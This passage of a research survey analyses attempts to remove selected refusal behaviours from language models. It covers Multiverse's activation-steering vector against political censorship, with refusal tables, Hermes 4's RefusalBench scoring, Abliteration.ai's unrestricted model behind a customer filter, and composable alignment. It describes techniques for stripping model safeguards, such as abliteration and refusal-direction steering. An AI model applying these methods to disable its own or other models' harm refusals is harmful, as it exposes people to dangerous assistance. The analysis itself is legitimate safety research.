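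They first had a judge model label several answers to each prompt. A keyword list would have missed many refusals, because these models often respond to a political question with state-aligned text instead of declining to answer. The judge model labeled such text as refusal, along with changes of subject and omissions.

The simplest vector is the difference between the average activations on refused and answered prompts, much like the refusal direction r. García-Ferrero and colleagues adjusted this difference to give less weight to dimensions that vary a lot among ordinary answers:

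v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the averages, Σ records how the activations vary across answered prompts, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose Δ is (2, 2), and ordinary answers vary independently along the two dimensions, with variances of 4 and 1. Ignoring λ, the adjusted vector is (0.5, 2). Scaled to length one, it is (0.24, 0.97), compared with (0.71, 0.71) without the adjustment. The adjustment therefore shifts the intervention away from the first dimension, along which ordinary answers vary more. The best version also gave more weight to prompts with clear-cut labels.

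The table shows the percentage of 340 political and 100 harmful requests that each model refused, and its accuracy on one set of engineering questions.

| Model | Political requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Engineering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters, unmodified | 92.4 | 99 | 76.9 |
| 80 billion, simple difference | 33.2 | 81 | 72.6 |
| 80 billion, best version | 23.8 | 99 | 67.7 |
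| 4 billion with reasoning, unmodified | 81.5 | 98 | 66.8 |
| 4 billion with reasoning, same method as best version | 34.7 | 78 | 66.2 |
| 4 billion without reasoning, unmodified | 89.1 | 99 | 61.6 |
| 4 billion without reasoning, same method as best version | 32.7 | 55 | 61.2 |

In the largest model, the best version cut political refusals by more than 68 percentage points and left the refusal rate for harmful requests unchanged. No other result in this group comes as close to demonstrating selective removal. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried eight combinations of method and prompts on that model, and the other seven left it refusing only 81% to 92% of harmful requests. The exception is unlikely to be luck, because a model that really refused 90% of such requests would refuse at least 99 out of 100 only about once in 3,000 attempts. But selectivity evidently depended on finding the right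 vector, which most of the combinations didn't produce.

The best version lost 9.2 points of accuracy on the engineering questions, far more than the smaller models did. Its refusal rate on the political prompts also fell to 23.8%, below the 30% to 40% that the researchers had considered reasonable because some of those prompts incite insurrection or involve serious crimes. The model may therefore have answered some requests that they thought it should decline.

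The method wasn't selective in the 4-billion-parameter models, and the one without reasoning lost almost half of its harm refusals. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in a similar way, while a large one has the capacity to represent them separately. This may be right, but they tested only one of the eight combinations on the small models. Even in the large model, seven of the eight failed to preserve all of the harm refusals, so a wider search might have found a selective vector for the small models too. The large model also has a different architecture, so size is only one possible explanation.

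The vector also affects refusals of political questions unrelated to China. Adding it with the opposite sign raised the large model's refusals of such questions, including ones about the European Union and Britain's health service, from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on general requests. Pushing political refusals towards 100% made the model refuse most general requests too. The vector therefore seems to combine a political component with a general refusal component, and the general one dominates when the steering is strong.

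The researchers acknowledge that they measured whether the model answered, not whether its answers were correct. Ko's abliterated Qwen model shows why this matters, since it stopped refusing questions about Tiananmen but still affirmed Beijing's position on Taiwan.

### Three protected categories in Hermes 4's benchmark

The American company Nous Research trained its Hermes 4 family of models to refuse few requests. It built the larger ones on Llama 3.1 and the smallest on Qwen3, using about 5 million training examples. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RefusalBench, a test with 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. A model earns points for answering, except in three categories where it earns them for refusing: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide and self-harm.

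The largest Hermes 4 model scored 57.1 when it reasoned before answering and 43.2 when it didn't. Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 21.7. Hermes 4 is more permissive, but the combined score doesn't show whether the model still refuses requests in the three protected categories.

If the prompts were spread evenly, those categories would hold about 16 of the 166, or 9.4%. With a the share of other prompts answered and p the share of protected prompts refused, the score would be

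score = 100 × (0.906a + 0.094p)

A model could score 57.1 by refusing every protected prompt and answering 53% of the others, or by refusing no protected prompt and answering 63% of the others. A model with no restrictions would score about 91, well above every model listed. The benchmark therefore gives far more credit for removing restrictions in general than for keeping the three protected ones.

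Teknium and colleagues present the reversed scoring as part of their evaluation of the model, not its training. The scoring shows which refusals they think a model should keep. The published score does not measure how selective Hermes 4 is in these categories.

Reasoning raised Hermes 4's RefusalBench score at all three sizes, and seems to have led to more answers on these prompts. In other cases, reasoning can give a model another chance to refuse, as in the experiment with GPT-OSS.

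### Abliteration.ai's filter and composable alignment

Abliteration.ai, which sells access to modified models for security testing, enforces restrictions outside the model. Its current model is a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company's homepage, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, advertises a model that answers requests others refuse and a gateway that applies each customer's rules. The gateway can allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request. In one example, it refuses a request to harass a colleague because the request matches a rule. In another, it masks patient details before the text reaches the model.

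Another company page, *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, describes the product as "full capability and an enforcement layer you control". The restrictions are applied by a filter outside the model, so one customer's gateway could block harassment and another's allow it while both use the same weights. SC Media reports that the company is also working on preventing violence, but not whether it plans to do this in the model or in the software around it.

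Outsiders can't easily check whether the modified weights themselves keep some restrictions. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company doesn't offer the weights for download and sells access only through its own servers. If the service declined requests about child abuse or self-harm, for example, a customer couldn't tell whether the weights, the gateway or some other filter was responsible. Even refusals that came from the weights could be left over by accident rather than kept on purpose. Suiche's modified GLM-5.3 complied far more readily with cybersecurity requests than with general harmful ones, so a version meant to have no restrictions could look deliberately selective. A fair test would run the weights with no filter, which only the company can do.

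Removing every restriction and then letting each customer add rules resembles what Hartford calls composable alignment. He says models trained on ChatGPT's answers absorb American popular culture, American law and what he sees as a liberal bias, and he argues that countries, religions and political parties should each have a model that suits them. He accepts that ChatGPT's restrictions are sensible for a public service but objects to building them into every model, because he thinks a community needs an unaligned model to build its own alignment on.

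Microsoft started with R1, which already had restrictions, and lifted some while strengthening others in the same round of training. This is evidence against the claim that developers need to start with an unaligned model. Starting with one might still be simpler, since they wouldn't have to find and counteract each unwanted refusal.

Hartford's post proposes rebuilding but doesn't present a rebuilt model, so it is harder to tell whether the approach works as neatly as he hopes. A community that trained its model to refuse help with crime could find that it also refused questions about health or law, as in Kasliwal and colleagues' experiment. Training on examples of what to answer would probably reduce this, as it seems to have done for Microsoft. A filter avoids the problem because it doesn't change the model, but anyone who runs the weights directly bypasses the filter.

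The next table sorts the cases. It lists the two sizes of Qwen model separately because the results differ.

| Case | Meant to go | Meant to stay | Evidence on what stayed | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Chinese political censorship | Reasoning ability | A smaller version still refused several harms | Selective by training, with harm barely tested |
| MAI-DS-R1 | Chinese political censorship | Harm refusals, which Microsoft strengthened | Microsoft's own test | Selective by training |
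| Multiverse, 80-billion model | Political refusals | Harm refusals | 99 of 100 before and after | Selective by steering |
| Multiverse, 4-billion models | Political refusals | Harm refusals | Fell to 78 and 55 of 100 | Attempted, not selective |
| Hermes 4 | Most refusals | Refusals in three categories | One combined score | Claimed but untested |
| Abliteration.ai | Refusals in general | Each customer's rules | No test of the unfiltered weights | Selective by outside filter |
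| Composable alignment | All refusals | Whatever the user adds | No rebuilt model | Proposed removal and rebuilding |

### Why political refusals may be easier to separate

The best evidence that these releases lifted only some restrictions concerns political refusals. Laboratory edits aimed at one kind of harm usually affected others too. One possible reason for the difference is that Chinese developers add political restrictions in separate training, with their own examples and stock replies. If so, a model might store them apart from its refusals of harmful requests.

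Political refusals follow a different pattern from refusals of harmful requests. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Chinese models refuse even a plain factual question about Tiananmen, however it is framed, as they would if they followed a rule about the topic. Microsoft's Phi-4 refuses harmful requests more often as they become more extreme, as it would if it judged their severity. Because the comparison is between models from different developers, it can't show that both patterns exist in one model.

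Refusals can be limited almost entirely to one topic. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), 120 prompts in 15 political categories produced only nine refusals before any intervention, including one for each of the eight Tiananmen prompts. Steering against a direction for political sensitivity reduced the Tiananmen refusals to zero. In related experiments, removing such a direction changed how three of four models responded, but a direction from one model didn't work in another. The automatic labels missed some refusals, so the exact counts are uncertain.

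A model's political refusals can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that GLM-Z1, a Chinese reasoning model, gave detailed answers to all 32 politically sensitive prompts in English but refused those about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Testing this unmodified model only in English would have found no refusals, so showing that a release has removed political restrictions requires tests in Chinese as well.

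DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1 seems to have learned stock replies. Rager and colleagues found that it often ended its reasoning as soon as it began. This happened in 96% of its refusals, but also in brief harmless answers and in long answers that followed official positions. When they forced the reasoning to end early on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, so the empty reasoning is mostly a symptom of refusal, not its cause. A memorised reply may be easier to train away than a broad tendency to avoid harm.

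*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) sets out a way to check whether Chinese models are stricter specifically about politics. It compares four Chinese and four American models on 58 pairs of political and non-political harmful requests of similar severity, using

D = (Chinese − American refusal rate on political requests) − (Chinese − American refusal rate on other requests)

If Chinese models refused 60% of the political requests and 50% of the others, and American models refused 20% and 45%, D, the gap between the two groups on political requests minus the gap on other requests, would be 40 − 5 = 35 points. There are 70 ways to label four of eight models as Chinese, so even the most extreme result would arise by chance one time in 70. A large D would support the claim that Chinese models received additional political training, but it would not show that a maker can undo that training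 without affecting other refusals.

Other evidence suggests that political and harm refusals share a mechanism. In Ko's study, abliteration eliminated Qwen's refusals on Tiananmen, although the refusal direction is normally computed from harmful requests. Multiverse's steering, which targeted political refusals, also removed many harm refusals in small models. Both results would make sense if a detector for political topics feeds the same final stage as the detectors for harm, as Yeo and colleagues' results suggested for different kinds of harm. None of the political studies traces this directly.

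Separate training may not be needed to explain the difference. A factual question about Tiananmen isn't harmful in the way that a request for malware is, so the model may never have represented the two alike. Joad and colleagues found that refusals of incomplete requests were easier to separate from crime refusals than hate speech refusals were, and political questions may resemble incomplete requests in this way. To test which explanation is right, researchers could train two copies of a model to refuse both harmful requests and questions about a harmless subject, such as gardening. One copy would learn both kinds of refusal together and the other in separate stages. If the gardening refusals could be removed equally well from both copies without weakening the others, the content of the requests would matter more than when the model learned to refuse them.
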